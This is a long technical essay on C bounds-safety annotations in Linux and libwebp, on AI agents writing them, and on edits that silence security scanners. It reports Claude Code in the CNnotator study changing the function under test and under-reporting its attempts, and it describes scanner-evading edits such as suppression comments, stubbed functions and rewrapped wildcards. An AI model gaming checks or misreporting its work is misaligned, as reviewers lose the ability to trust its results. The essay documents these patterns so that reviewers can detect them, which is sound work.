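Here `upper(new_buf)` is the end of the buffer, so the subtraction gives the number of elements that exist. If the earlier example used an annotated pointer instead of the flexible array, a count of 12 would stop the program at the assignment, before any array access, because the buffer has only 10 elements. With a count of 8, the assignment would succeed and the program would stop later, at index 8 or 9. The extension therefore catches a count that is too high, but it can't detect one that is too low, because a program may legitimately use only part of a buffer.

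The design also exposes some errors at compile time. The compiler rejects code unless it assigns the pointer and the count side by side, with no side effects in between. It treats a function parameter or structure field without an annotation as a pointer to a single object, so using one as an array is a compile error. With plain `counted_by`, a missing annotation produces no message.

The design document reports that -fbounds-safety is used on millions of lines of production code in a consumer operating system. But LLVM's *Adoption Guide for -fbounds-safety* says that the main LLVM project does not include the feature yet, and points to a preview in a separate copy of the code. The guide recommends converting one C file at a time and running the test suite after each, since a wrong annotation can stop a working program.

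### Ways around the check

A program that adopts `-fbounds-safety` still has to exchange pointers with code that hasn't, so the extension provides ways to switch the checks off. A pointer with the annotation `__unsafe_indexable` behaves like a plain C pointer, with no checks. Pointers from system headers get this treatment by default. The compiler won't convert such a pointer to a checked one through a cast, but a programmer can force the conversion:

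```c
int *buf = __unsafe_forge_bidi_indexable(int *, get_buf(), 48);
```

The last argument is a size in bytes, which the compiler doesn't verify. If `get_buf()` returns a 40-byte buffer but the stated size gives the wide pointer room for 12 integers, a later assignment with a count of 12 passes the check, even though the buffer holds only 10. If the programmer gives the number of elements, 10, instead of the number of bytes, the program will stop at the third integer. A second function, `__unsafe_forge_single`, turns a pointer into a checked pointer to one object.

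A single line, `__ptrcheck_abi_assume_unsafe_indexable()`, goes much further by making function parameters and structure fields without annotations unchecked by default. The build command still includes `-fbounds-safety`, but the compiler stops objecting to unannotated parameters because it no longer checks them.

These conversions have legitimate uses. In the design document's example, an older library returns a buffer from one function and its size from another, and the programmer combines the two. That conversion is as reliable as the function that returns the size. But a person or an agent can also use a forced conversion to quickly get rid of a compile error. All the names above contain the word "unsafe", so a text search finds them in a change. It won't find every problem, because incorrect ordinary casts can still break the bounds in some cases, and files compiled without the flag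 get none of the checks.

### Counts that describe something else

Linux relies on `counted_by`, which doesn't verify a count when the program sets it. In the cases below, people wrote the wrong annotations or scripts proposed them, but a language model adding the same attribute has to establish the same facts.

In a driver for an Intel sensor controller, the packet structure has an array, `buf`, and a length field, `len`, which an annotation gave as the size of `buf`. Hans de Goede (2025) explains in *mei*, a patch for the driver, that `len` holds the length of the packet without its checksum, not the space available in `buf`. Whenever the driver appended the four-byte checksum, the kernel reported a "4 byte write of buffer size 0", because the annotated size left no room after the packet. The real buffer nearly always had plenty of room. The error became a published vulnerability, CVE-2025-37816.

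A tag in de Goede's patch traces the fault to the commit that first added the driver, so the annotation was probably wrong from the start. In kernels built with GCC, it had no effect until GCC 15 began to honour the attribute, and then it became harmful with no change to the driver. Deleting the annotation would have been the simplest repair, but de Goede kept the protection, according to the advisory text on the site of Mondoo, a security company. Most packets use a buffer of a known maximum size, so the patch gave them a fixed-size array, which the fortified functions can check without a count.

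The file system bcachefs had a similar error, which took longer to find. Its structure `bch_xattr` stores an extended attribute, a named value attached to a file. A one-line change by Thorsten Blum, in *bcachefs*, produced this:

```c
__u8   x_name_len;
__le16 x_val_len;
__u8   x_name[] __counted_by(x_name_len);
```

The `x_name` array holds the name followed by the value, so the annotation is wrong even though the names make it look right. If a name takes 10 bytes and its value takes 20, the array has 30 bytes but the count covers only the first 10. Any access to the value then looks like an overflow. A reviewer could not have seen this from the one-line change or the structure's definition.

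Jan Hendrik Farr raised the first alarm during work on Linux 6.12, reporting in *erroneous buffer overflow detected in bch2_xattr_validate* that a kernel built with Clang 18.1.8 could not mount its root file system after the annotation was added. The immediate cause was a Clang bug that calculated the array's size as zero. Developers dealt with the compiler bug and left the annotation in place. Users were still getting false overflow reports in May 2025, when Farr (2025), in a reply on the mailing list, finally established with the bcachefs developer Alan Huang what the array contained.

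Huang fairly objected that both compilers' documentation requires the array to have *at least* `count` elements, and an array of 30 bytes does have at least 10. Farr answered that the compilers treat the count as the exact size. In the worked example, a count of 8 for a 10-element buffer satisfies the documented rule but still stops a legitimate access. Huang then removed the annotation from *bcachefs*. That left the array without this protection, but no field in the structure held the combined length that a correct annotation would need.

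Sometimes a structure has no field that holds an array's allocated size. The kernel's `unwind_cache` structure, which stores a record of function calls, has a field called `nr_entries` followed by an array called `entries`. Steven Rostedt (2025) explains in *unwind* that this pattern "triggers lots of scripts" to propose `__counted_by(nr_entries)`. The kernel allocates the array to fill a 4-kilobyte block, which on a 64-bit machine leaves space for 510 entries. Another function fills in some of them and reports how many it added, and the kernel sets `nr_entries` only after that. Because the field records how much of the array is in use, an annotation based on it would very likely stop the function that fills the array.

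Rostedt couldn't name the true capacity in the declaration either, because the capacity depends on the size of the structure being declared. The patch puts the limit's name, `UNWIND_MAX_ENTRIES`, in a comment between the array's brackets to keep scripts from proposing the annotation again.

The fields for used space and allocated space are easy to confuse because both are counts of the same thing. A structure for naming crash files records used space in `used` and allocated space in `size`. In Cook's *Merge tag 'hardening-v7.0-rc1'*, a set of changes for Linux 7.0, the annotation on the structure's buffer correctly names `size`. A reviewer can tell the two fields apart by finding the allocation and checking which field stores the number passed to it.

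### Counts set too late

Even the right field gives the wrong limit if the program uses the array before setting it. In the kernel's code for passing device events to user programs, two lines were in this order:

```c
memcpy(vevent->event_data, event_data, data_len);
vevent->data_len = data_len;
```

The first line does the copy while the count still has its old value, and the count is correct only after the second line. Silva (2025) fixed the error in *iommufd/driver* by swapping the lines.

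Silva's guide says that this order was quite common in Linux, where it did no harm until somebody added an annotation. In one example, a wireless driver sets `datalen` after copying the data, in the same function that allocates the buffer. Silva therefore advises auditing all code that uses the array or its counter before annotating the array. The diff for the annotation may not show any of that code.

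A subtler version of this error can occur in loops. A second wireless driver wrote each entry to `channel_list[num_channels++]`, which uses the counter as the index and then increases it. The first pass therefore writes to index 0 while the count is still 0, when no index is in bounds. The fix is either to increase the counter first and write to the index one below it, or to use a separate variable for the index.

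The same mistake was still turning up in August 2026, in code for Compute Express Link, a standard for connecting memory and other devices to processors. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-80639 kernel* (2026) describes it in a test module, where the kernel reported a "32 byte write of buffer size 0". OSV's *CVE-2026-80640* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a 48-byte case in a driver. Both entries call the kernel's report a false positive, and developers fixed both cases by setting the count earlier.

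The size in these messages is zero because the kernel often fills new memory with zeros. With an unset count, the check then blocks every copy, which makes the mistake easy to notice. If a program doesn't clear its memory, the field contains whatever was last stored there, and the check could refuse a valid copy or permit an oversized one. The GCC documentation in *Provide counted_by attribute to flexible array member field (PR108896)* describes the result of breaking the rule as undefined.

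One remedy is to have the allocation code set the count. LLVM's *[Clang] Add __builtin_counted_by_ref builtin* (2024) adds a function that finds an array's counter, so an allocation macro can immediately set it to the same number it used to request the memory. This prevents the count from being set too late or not matching the size at allocation. The function does nothing if the array has no `counted_by` attribute, so code that must also work with older compilers still has to set the field itself.

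All the errors in these Linux cases made the limit too low. Developers found most of them because the kernel stopped something legitimate, and Rostedt predicted the same result for the annotation that scripts kept proposing. A count that is too high does not cause this kind of failure, so these reports cannot show how common that error is.

### Annotations that disappear from the build

An annotation with a correct count can still do nothing. In Linux, the annotation is a macro, `__counted_by`, which expands to the `counted_by` attribute if the compiler supports it and to nothing if it doesn't. Without that support, the build still succeeds, but the kernel runs without the check. This is deliberate, since Linux has to compile with older tools. `-fbounds-safety` code works the same way on other compilers, using a header that defines its annotations as nothing.

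Linux uses a separate macro, `__counted_by_ptr`, for a pointer to a buffer elsewhere in memory, because compilers added support for pointers later. These are the oldest versions for which the kernel turns each annotation on:

| Annotation | GCC | Clang |
|---|---|---|
| `__counted_by` (flexible arrays) | 15.1 | 19.1.3 |
| `__counted_by_ptr` (pointers) | 16 | 22 |

Clang introduced the attribute in version 18, but the Clang figure in the first row is higher. A patch by Farr (2024) raised it after two compiler bugs produced false alarms. Clang versions before 19.1.2 could report a size of zero, and versions before 19.1.3 could report a size that was wrong by four bytes.

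The second bug arose because there are two ways to compute the size of a whole structure. Suppose a structure has an 8-byte field, a 4-byte count and an array of 4-byte integers. The array starts at byte 12, but the C operator `sizeof` gives 16, because the compiler pads the structure to a multiple of 8. Adding the array's size to `sizeof` therefore gives four bytes more than adding it to the array's starting position. If the program used the larger figure and the compiler the smaller, a legitimate copy of the whole structure would look four bytes too long. LLVM's *[Clang] Disable use of the counted_by attribute for whole struct pointers* resolved this by no longer using the count for whole-structure sizes, which is also how GCC behaves. The count is therefore used to check copies into `r->values` but not copies into `r`.

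Farr's patch disabled every `__counted_by` in kernels built with the affected versions, including the annotations that worked. This was reasonable because a false zero had prevented a machine from starting. But the annotations stayed in the source, with no sign there that they are off. Farr, in *disable __counted_by for clang < 19.1.3*, also asked maintainers to apply the change to older kernels from version 6.6 onward. Anyone who built an updated kernel with Clang 18 would have lost these checks.

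Linux includes a negative test that can reveal this. Its LKDTM module deliberately triggers bugs so that developers can see whether the kernel's protections respond. The test `FAM_BOUNDS` allocates five elements, sets the count to four and accesses index 4. The fifth element keeps the test from corrupting memory if the check is missing. If the access succeeds, the module prints a line beginning with "FAIL". On a compiler without support, it adds that the failure is expected, but the kernel is still unprotected. Cook's Linux 7.0 changes added a similar test, `PTR_BOUNDS`, for annotated pointers.

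These tests show whether a particular build can enforce a count, but not whether somebody chose the right field for a particular structure. Checking the field requires the two accesses at that structure's own boundary. A passing test also doesn't guarantee that the compiler uses the count for every kind of access. In June 2026, Cook (2026), in *[Clang][counted_by] Honor counted_by in __bdos on direct struct access*, corrected a case in which Clang did not use the attribute when code accessed a structure directly. The boundary test should therefore access the array the same way the program does, and be built with the same compiler and options as the released version.

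## What AI agents got right and wrong when they wrote bounds annotations

Google DeepMind's CodeMender has written bounds annotations for the image library libwebp and for the Linux kernel, and the commits and review threads are public. They cover only changes that people judged good enough to submit, so they can show which mistakes got through but not how many drafts the developers threw away. A research tool called CNnotator offers a more controlled test.

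### Annotations and forced conversions in libwebp

When Popa and Flynn announced CodeMender, they illustrated its reasoning with a `-fbounds-safety` error on a pointer named `bit_depths`. libwebp's *Add fbounds-safety annotations for bit_depths* appears to be the result. According to the commit message, the pointer starts in a structure with two arrays and passes through three functions, and another function allocates both arrays using the field `num_symbols`. The commit annotates both arrays with that field. Checking the allocation in the same way could have exposed the wrong fields in the Linux cases.

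Several other libwebp commits have the same kind of long "Reasoning" message. Arman Hasanzadeh, whom the announcement credits, submitted two of these commits. CodeMender's name doesn't appear in the messages, so the commits' link to it is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

One of these commits concerns `VP8BitWriter`, a structure that libwebp uses to write compressed data. Its `buf` field points to the output buffer. Without an annotation, `-fbounds-safety` assumes that the field points to a single byte, so the compiler flagged four places where the code used it as an array. *Add fbounds-safety annotations for VP8BitWriter* (Hasanzadeh, 2025) fixed this by annotating `buf` with `__sized_by_or_null(max_pos)`, which tells the compiler that `max_pos` holds the buffer's size in bytes and that the pointer may be null.

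The annotation caused a new build error in the function that enlarges the buffer. The function gets its memory from libwebp's own allocator, `WebPSafeMalloc`, which at that time returned a pointer without a size. The compiler refuses to store such a pointer in a checked field. The agent resolved the error with a forced conversion:

```c
bw->buf = __unsafe_forge_bidi_indexable(uint8_t*, new_buf, new_size);
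```

This is one of the escape hatches described in the previous section. This use is legitimate because `new_size` is the size of the new buffer, but the build would also have succeeded with a larger number.

A later commit dealt with the problem in a better place by annotating `WebPSafeMalloc` itself, so that the allocator returns a pointer with a size attached. The allocator still contains one forced conversion, right after the call to `malloc`, and it uses the same byte count as that call. Code that relies on the allocator's annotation no longer has to repeat the size, which removes a chance to get it wrong.

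### Assignments that change nothing

`VP8BitReader` is the matching structure for reading compressed data. Its pointer `buf` moves forward through the data toward the end, marked by `buf_end`. *Add fbounds-safety annotations for VP8BitReader* (Hasanzadeh, 2025) describes annotating `buf` with `__ended_by(buf_end)` so that the compiler uses `buf_end` as the limit.

The compiler requires a program to assign a pointer and its limit side by side. When libwebp moves `buf` forward, the end of the data stays where it is, so the original code had no second assignment. The agent added one wherever the code changes `buf`:

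```c
br->buf_end = br->buf_end;
```

The line sets a value to itself only to satisfy the compiler. It doesn't weaken anything, because the limit is unchanged and the compiler can still compare the new position with it. But a person or an agent who doesn't know the rule could mistake the line for a leftover and delete it while tidying the code. A build without `-fbounds-safety` would still succeed, so only a build with the option would expose the mistake.

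The same structure has a third pointer, `buf_max`, which marks the last position from which the program can safely read several bytes at once. The agent annotated it `__unsafe_indexable`, which turns checking off, because the arithmetic on it was hard to express without changing the structure's layout in memory. This probably loses little protection if the code only compares other pointers with `buf_max` and doesn't read through it.

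### Which pointers stayed unchecked

The agent used the same escape hatch on pointers that matter more. libwebp's *Merge "Add fbounds-safety annotations for VP8LBitWriter." into main* annotates the bit writer for lossless images. It sets a limit on the pointer to the start of the buffer but none on `cur`, which a code comment calls the "current write position".

| Pointer | What it marks | Annotation | Does the compiler check accesses through it? |
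|---|---|---|---|
| `buf` in `VP8BitWriter` | Start of the output buffer | Size in `max_pos` | Yes |
| `buf` in `VP8BitReader` | Current read position | Ends at `buf_end` | Yes |
| `buf_max` in `VP8BitReader` | Last position for a wide read | Unsafe | No |
| `buf` in `VP8LBitWriter` | Start of the output buffer | Ends at `end` | Yes |
| `cur` in `VP8LBitWriter` | Current write position | Unsafe | No |
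| `start` in the Huffman table segment | Start of the table memory | Count in `size` | Yes |
| `curr_table` in the Huffman table segment | Where the next table goes | Unsafe | No |

The unchecked pointers all point inside a buffer rather than to its start. Such pointers are harder to annotate, and two of the three mark where the program will write next. A count of annotated structures would include all four of these structures, even though the compiler would not check for an overflow through `cur`. The code may still have its own manual check, as it does for `curr_table`.

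libwebp builds its Huffman lookup tables from numbers in the image file, so an attacker can influence how large they become. Attackers used CVE-2023-4863, an out-of-bounds write in the function `BuildHuffmanTable`, to break into iPhones without any action by the owner. A Debian patch file (Rabaud, *Package*) includes the September 2023 fix.

To build a table, the current code first runs `BuildHuffmanTable` without writing anything, to count the entries the table needs. It then compares that count, `total_size`, with the space left in the current memory segment and allocates a new segment if necessary. Finally, it runs the function again to fill in the table. libwebp's *Add fbounds-safety annotations in huffman_utils.c/.h* makes this last step use a checked pointer, but it forcibly converts the unchecked `curr_table` into that pointer, with `total_size` as the limit.

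Suppose 300 entries remain in the segment and the table needs 400. If the comparison works, the program allocates a new segment and the limit of 400 is safe. If a later edit broke the comparison, the checked pointer's limit would still be 400, and nothing would stop the last 100 writes from going past the end of the segment. If instead the second run tried to write 450 entries after the first had counted 400, the check would stop the program at the 401st. So the annotation catches a disagreement between the two runs, while preventing writes past the actual end of the memory still depends on the old manual comparison.

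A stronger version seems possible. Because `start` has a verified size, a checked pointer that began there and moved forward to the current position would carry the segment's real limits without a forced conversion. The commit message gives the memory layout as the reason for leaving `curr_table` unchecked inside the structure, but that doesn't obviously rule out calculating the limits at the call.

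Elsewhere in the same commit, the agent found an exact count that a person could easily get wrong. The function `ReplicateValue` writes to every `step`-th entry below `end`. With `end` at 8 and `step` at 2, it writes to entries 6, 4, 2 and 0, so it needs 7 entries. The agent used `end - step + 1` as the count, which gives 7. The more obvious choice, `end`, would have been too strict, because a call that starts at the second entry of an eight-entry table has only 7 entries left, and requiring 8 could stop it. The agent also rewrote the loop to change a copy of `end`, since changing `end` itself would have changed the count.

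According to the commit message, the calls to `ReplicateValue` also needed forced conversions, but the diff has none on those calls. In March 2026 the file, *huffman utils* (Joshi, 2012), still had ordinary calls there, and nobody had reverted the annotations. The code is safer than its description, but a reviewer who relied on the message for the list of escape hatches would have had the wrong list.

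### What "unexploitable" covers

Popa and Flynn wrote that with the annotations, CVE-2023-4863 and most other overflows in the annotated parts of the project would have been "rendered unexploitable forever". The limit to annotated parts matters, because on October 25, 2025, nineteen days after the announcement, a change listed in libwebp's *Commit Graph* (2025) was still preparing the decoder and the demuxer (which splits a file into its parts) for annotations. The change replaced calls such as `memcpy` with versions marked unsafe, and made unannotated pointers in those files unchecked by default. This is a normal first step that lets the project compile while people convert it piece by piece, but it also means that the checks would not have covered an overflow in the decoder's own files.

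The default also remains after conversion. The Huffman file still had it in March 2026, so any parameter that lacks an annotation there goes unchecked. One is `code_lengths` in `BuildHuffmanTable`. Its caller has a count for the array, but the count is lost at the call. The loop that reads the array appears to stop at the right place, so this is a gap in the protection and not a known bug.

The claim also depends on how the library is built. *Add WEBP_ENABLE_FBOUNDS_SAFETY to CMakeLists.txt* (mxms, 2025) made the checks a build option, initially for libwebp's utility code only, and its example uses a compiler built from a separate copy of LLVM. The annotations are macros so that the library stays portable, and *Create src/utils/bounds_safety.h* (mxms, 2025) lists "off everywhere" as one of the configurations. A program that uses an ordinary build of libwebp gets none of the new checks, even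 if the source code contains the annotations.

The claim is reasonable when the checks are on and the limit is correct, because the program would stop at the first write past the end of the table. An attacker could still crash it with a malicious image, but could no longer use the overflow to run code.

### The block-layer queue in Linux

Linux patches go to a public mailing list, where the people responsible for that part of the kernel can question them. On February 19, 2026, the Clang developer Bill Wendling sent a one-line change to the block layer, the part of the kernel that passes requests to storage devices. He labelled it as generated by Gemini and reviewed by himself (Wendling, 2026, in *blkdev*). A second version credited CodeMender.

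Modern drives accept requests through several hardware queues at once. The kernel keeps an array, `queue_hw_ctx`, with one entry per queue, and stores the number of queues in `nr_hw_queues`. The patch connects the two by adding `__counted_by_ptr(nr_hw_queues)` to the array's declaration.

The number of queues can change while the system is running, and the kernel can't update the array and the count at the same instant. According to the patch, the count still never exceeds the array's real size.

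| Change | Array has room for | Count | Effect during the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing from 4 to 8, new array in place | 8 | 4 | Checks allow only the first 4 |
| Growing from 4 to 8, count updated | 8 | 8 | Exact |
| Shrinking from 8 to 4, count updated | 8 | 4 | Checks allow only the first 4 |

The argument is sound about overflows, but it covers only counts that are too high. While the array is growing, the count is briefly too low, and if any code used one of the new entries through the annotated field then, the kernel would report a false overflow. The late counts in the previous section come from the same mistake.

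Wendling had tested the patch by booting the kernel and running its general self-tests, which could have missed this. Daniel Wagner, a SUSE developer, replied that a separate collection called blktests included tests that change the number of queues at runtime, and he wasn't sure that the self-tests touched this code. Wendling had not used blktests before and asked how to run them. Wagner named `block/029` and `block/040`, which use a simulated drive, and `nvme/048`, which uses a network connection to storage. Wendling ran all three, and they passed. Wagner approved the patch, and Jens Axboe, who maintains the block layer, applied it.

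The commit in the main kernel tree (Wendling, in *block*) records the blktests run instead of the self-tests. Nobody appears to have reverted or corrected the annotation since. It is probably right, and the reviewer's question led to much better evidence for it.

All three tests check that legitimate use still works, but none tries to go past the end of the array. Nobody in the thread mentions which compiler built the test kernel, either, or whether the bounds checks were on. `__counted_by_ptr` needs a very recent compiler (Wendling and Cook, 2026), and with an older one, the kernel would have passed the same tests with no annotation in effect. Wendling works on Clang and may well have used a recent version, but the commit doesn't show this.

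### XFS and the order of two lines

On March 3, 2026, Wendling sent a CodeMender patch for XFS, a file system. The structure in question describes a request to list a file's extended attributes. Its field `buffer` points to the memory for the results, and `bufsize` holds the size. Wendling, in *xfs*, goes through the three places that set up the structure. In two of them, the code set the pointer first and the size second. The patch swaps the lines:

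```c
context.bufsize = round_down(bufsize, sizeof(uint32_t));
context.buffer = buffer;
```

The old order was harmless because nothing used the buffer between the two lines. The new order makes a later edit less likely to use the buffer before the size is set. At the third location, the pointer stays empty, so there is nothing to overflow. The rounding in the first line is also safe. A buffer of 1,023 bytes gets a count of 1,020, and the code that fills the buffer starts from the same rounded number.

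This patch is careful and avoids the most common error in the human-written annotations. However, its written explanation names one of the edited functions as `xfs_xattr_list`, when the diff changes `xfs_vn_listxattr`. The second version had the same mistake, and no reviewer mentioned it.

The maintainers asked about other things. Christoph Hellwig wanted a comment moved to make the line easier to read. Darrick Wong pointed out that developers also copy this file into the XFS tools that run outside the kernel, and asked how hard it would be to carry the annotation over and whether it brought any new type checking. Wendling answered that a header for such programs turns the attribute off, and that the compilers check only that the counter is an integer, so "nothing earth shattering". The annotation therefore does nothing in those tools, by design. Both reviewers approved the second version,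 and Carlos Maiolino queued it for a coming kernel release. The thread doesn't show whether later kernels kept the annotation unchanged.

Wendling had tested the patch with xfstests, the file system's own test suite. As with the block layer, this is good evidence that the change breaks nothing, but it doesn't directly show that the change stops an overflow.

### A test that passes without the protection

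In August 2026, Wendling tried to supply a test for an annotation. The patch adds a test in KUnit, the kernel's framework for unit tests, for a structure that stores a list of function calls. Wendling (2026), in *lib/tests*, credits help from a model called Gemini Next and copies the message to a CodeMender address. The description promises to verify that the field `max_entries` "correctly limits and validates access" to the array `entries`. The central part of the test is this:

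```c
unsigned long entries_buf[4];
struct stack_trace trace = {
    .entries = entries_buf,
    .max_entries = 4,
};

trace.entries[0] = 0xdeadbeef;
trace.entries[1] = 0xbeefcafe;
trace.entries[2] = 0xcafebabe;
trace.entries[3] = 0x12345678;
```

The test then reads the four values back and confirms that they match. The buffer has room for four numbers and the test writes only four, so C permits every write with or without an annotation. The test is vacuous, meaning it would still pass if somebody removed the protection. A negative test would use a five-element buffer, set the count to four, write to the fifth element and pass only if the kernel flagged that write.

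| State of the annotation | Result of the submitted test | Result of a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (`max_entries`) | Pass | Pass |
| Deleted | Pass | Fail |
| Present, but the compiler ignores it | Pass | Fail |
| Wrong field, with a value of 0 | Fail | Pass |

Three reviewers objected within two days. Kuan-Wei Chiu asked whether the test shouldn't trigger an out-of-bounds access on purpose. David Gow observed that deleting the attribute would change nothing and asked whether the test could ever fail. He could see it failing only if the attribute were completely broken or somebody pointed it at a different field. Wendling agreed with Chiu that the test showed only that existing behaviour still worked with the new attribute. That has some value, as the last row of the table shows, but it doesn't match the description.

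The test would not have run on most current machines, because it skips itself on kernels for modern processor types, where the structure doesn't exist. Someone scanning the results would see a test named `stacktrace_counted_by` and no failure.

The reviewers disagreed about what a better test would be. Thomas Weißschuh argued that one dedicated test should cover the attribute for the whole kernel, and was fairly sure, correctly, that it already existed. In *compiler_types*, Cook (2025) had proposed `__counted_by_ptr` together with the `PTR_BOUNDS` test. Gow thought even a proper out-of-bounds test would add little here, because the attribute is unlikely to stop working by itself, and suggested keeping the annotation and dropping the test.

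Gow's point applies beyond this patch. The test creates its own buffer and sets `max_entries` to the matching size, so even a negative version would only test the compiler. An annotation can be wrong if the kernel's real code doesn't always set the field to the buffer's actual size, and a test that sets both numbers itself can't detect that. Checking it requires running the code that allocates the buffer or reading every place that sets the field, as was done for the XFS patch.

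### CNnotator and tests that come from the annotation

The libwebp and Linux changes are individual cases, but *CNnotator* (Byrnes and Dodds, 2026) measured how often models succeed at annotating a fixed set of C functions. The annotations are in CN, a language for stating what memory a function needs when it starts and gives back when it ends. For a function that fills an array of `n` integers, the annotation should claim elements 0 to `n - 1`. CN statements are more detailed than `counted_by`, but both require the model to work out how much memory the function uses.

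The tool processes a project one function at a time. It first has the model judge whether the function is unsafe for every input, for example because it uses memory it has already released. If not, the model receives the project's source code and a guide to CN about 400 lines long, and writes an annotation. A script inserts the annotation, so the model can't alter the function. CN then generates 100 inputs that fit the annotation and runs the function on each. If a run fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to six times.

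Byrnes and Dodds used 31 functions that have a correct annotation. Fourteen came from CN's own examples, and Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 generated the other 17 as harder cases.

| Model | Annotated in the end | Annotated on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30 of 31 (96.8%) | 28 (90.3%) |
| o4-mini | 26 (83.9%) | 23 (74.2%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 (77.4%) | 23 (74.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 22 (71.0%) | 20 (64.5%) |
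| o3-mini | 20 (64.5%) | 19 (61.3%) |

The first-attempt success rates are slightly inflated because the tool asked again from scratch, up to twice, when an annotation had a syntax error, and the researchers still counted the result as one attempt. With only 31 functions, o3's success rate also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 83% to nearly 100%. Most of the functions are under 50 lines and have simple control flow, and the set excludes complex pointer arithmetic, which is where the libwebp agent turned to escape hatches. Current models would probably do better, since all five tested are old by December 2026 standards.

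The most visible failure is that the model never finds an annotation that passes, which the tool reports automatically. A more serious failure would be an annotation that passes all 100 runs but is wrong for some other input. Byrnes and Dodds looked for such cases by hand, checking everything o3 had annotated and the harder functions for the other models, and found none. This is encouraging, and it is stronger evidence than a test score because people read the results.

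The remaining failure is an annotation that claims too much, which the researchers describe as a way for the model to "cheat". Their example is a function that receives an array and its length, and an annotation that claims twice that length. The tests can't catch this, because CN creates the test memory from the annotation. For a function that writes 10 elements:

| Elements the annotation claims | Memory that CN creates for the test | Elements the function writes | Test result |
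|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 10 | Fail |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Pass |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | Pass |

A model that kept getting errors could therefore stop them by claiming more memory in its annotations, just as an agent can stop "permission denied" errors by allowing access to a whole folder. The access-policy tests described earlier had a related weakness, since they too took their conditions from the policy under test.

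Byrnes and Dodds consider excess claims acceptable because a claim in CN is a requirement on the function's callers. An excessive claim is still valid, but it makes the function harder to use. They gave the model the whole program to help it choose a sensible size, then checked by hand and found no annotation that conflicted with how the rest of the file used the function. Their reasoning holds in CN as long as somebody also checks the callers. It would not hold if a developer copied the same number into a `counted_by` annotation, where an excessive count permits an overflow.

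All the models recognised the deliberately unsafe functions, which released memory twice or used it after release, and declined to annotate them. Declining is important because the only annotations that pass for a faulty function are false. The researchers expect subtler faults, such as an access just past the end of an array, to be harder to spot.

Byrnes and Dodds also rebuilt the tool on Claude Code, which edits files directly and decides for itself what to do next. This took less than a day, compared with several weeks for the original, and the new version performed about as well as the o3 version in limited manual tests. But Claude Code could change the function under test instead of reporting that it had found no annotation. In one case it reported 3 attempts when the logs recorded 8, and later explained that it had left out the attempts it "deemed unimportant". The researchers concluded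 that the fixed script is currently the safer design for unsupervised work.

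## Fixes that silence a warning or weaken a check

Other kinds of hardening allow shortcuts like the inflated memory claims that CNnotator's tests accept. Scanners, compilers and test suites all measure something narrower than security, so an edit can change their results without making the code safer.

A static scanner reports a finding wherever code matches one of its rules. An edit can remove a finding by making the code safe, by rewriting the dangerous operation in a form the rule doesn't match, or by telling the scanner to skip the line. The scanner's output is the same in all three cases.

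An agent can use a scanner's output to decide when to stop. *LLMSecConfig* (2025) describes a system that keeps repairing a Kubernetes configuration until no issues remain or it runs out of attempts. Jha, Anand and colleagues explain in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) that when an agent works unattended, a person approves only the finished change and doesn't have to see the earlier attempts.

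### Edits that stop a scanner from reporting

The most direct shortcut is a suppression comment. Python's `eval` runs any text as code, so an attacker who controls `data` in this example can run whatever they like:

```diff
-    return eval(data)
+    return eval(data)  # nosemgrep
```

The comment tells the scanner Semgrep to ignore the line, and the program behaves exactly as before. According to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), Cisco's ai-deep-sast flags the old line but not the new one, because it runs Semgrep without the option that overrides these comments. Its reports don't show or count suppressed findings, so someone who reads only the report can't tell that anything is missing. Another tool, raptor, does override Semgrep's suppression comments, but its optional compiler scan doesn't override the equivalent markers for compiler warnings. A separate part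 of raptor is safer because it looks for those markers and doesn't treat a lack of compiler warnings as proof that the code is safe.

The sign to look for in the diff is a new `nosemgrep`, a compiler pragma that turns off a warning, or a similar marker with no reason attached. Suppression can be the right response to a false alarm. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first classifies each warning as true or false, then repairs the true ones and suppresses the others. In one of its examples, following the scanner's documentation would mean deleting an "unused" field that the program needs. A good suppression names the rule and explains why it is wrong in this place, so the reviewer can check the explanation.

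An edit can also remove the code that the rule matches, along with the feature it provided:

```diff
 def load_session(data):
-    return pickle.loads(data)
+    return None
```

Python's `pickle.loads` can run code hidden in the data it reads, so scanners flag it. The new version is safe, but users can no longer resume a session. A test of that feature would catch the mistake. An emptied function does more harm when the function was itself a protection:

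```diff
 def may_edit(user, doc):
-    return user.id == doc.owner_id
+    return True
```

Tests in which owners edit their own documents still pass, and a rule that flags dangerous calls has no matches. In both diffs, the sign of the problem is a function body reduced to a constant, a `pass` or a "not implemented" error.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, hypothesize that models could earn high security scores by writing empty functions, since many benchmarks measure security and functionality on separate tasks. Their main evidence concerns SVEN, a 2023 method for steering models toward secure code. Its output scored 71.91% on security alone, but 29.14% on a joint measure that also required the code to work. The drop shows that code can score well on security even when much of it is broken, but not how much of the broken code consisted of stubs and how much had ordinary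 bugs.

The paper also gives an example of a scanner missing a flaw without anyone trying to hide it. SVEN wrote a function that loads an attacker's data with `cPickle.loads` inside a `try` block. The scanner CodeQL reported no vulnerability because the `try` block interrupted its data tracing. Another scanner, Bandit, flagged the function, as did GPT-4o.

### Configuration repairs that satisfy the scanner

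Cloud engineers often describe servers, networks and permissions in text files, which tools such as Terraform and Kubernetes turn into running systems. A scanner called Checkov checks these files against a library of rules. Unit tests rarely cover such files, so the scanner's result matters more than it does for program code.

Suppose that a rule flags any permission whose `Resource` is the string `"*"`, meaning every resource:

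```diff
   Action   = "s3:DeleteObject"
-  Resource = "*"
+  Resource = ["*"]
```

AWS treats a list with one item the same as the item by itself, so the account can still delete every file it could before, but a rule that looks only for a plain string finds no match. A reviewer should be suspicious when a dangerous value moves into a list, a variable, another statement or another file.

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) found repairs of this sort in an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model had one attempt at repairing each of the same 96 Terraform files, 28 with a deliberately added flaw and 68 from real projects. Gemini's repairs cleared the targeted finding in 83.3% of cases, but only 10.4% left a file with no findings at all. The second figure makes the repairs look worse than they were, because the prompt asked for a minimal patch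 and some files may have had other problems from the start. A fairer measure of side effects comes from 23 of the files with added flaws, where the researchers judged every repair correct but 10 repairs introduced at least one new finding.

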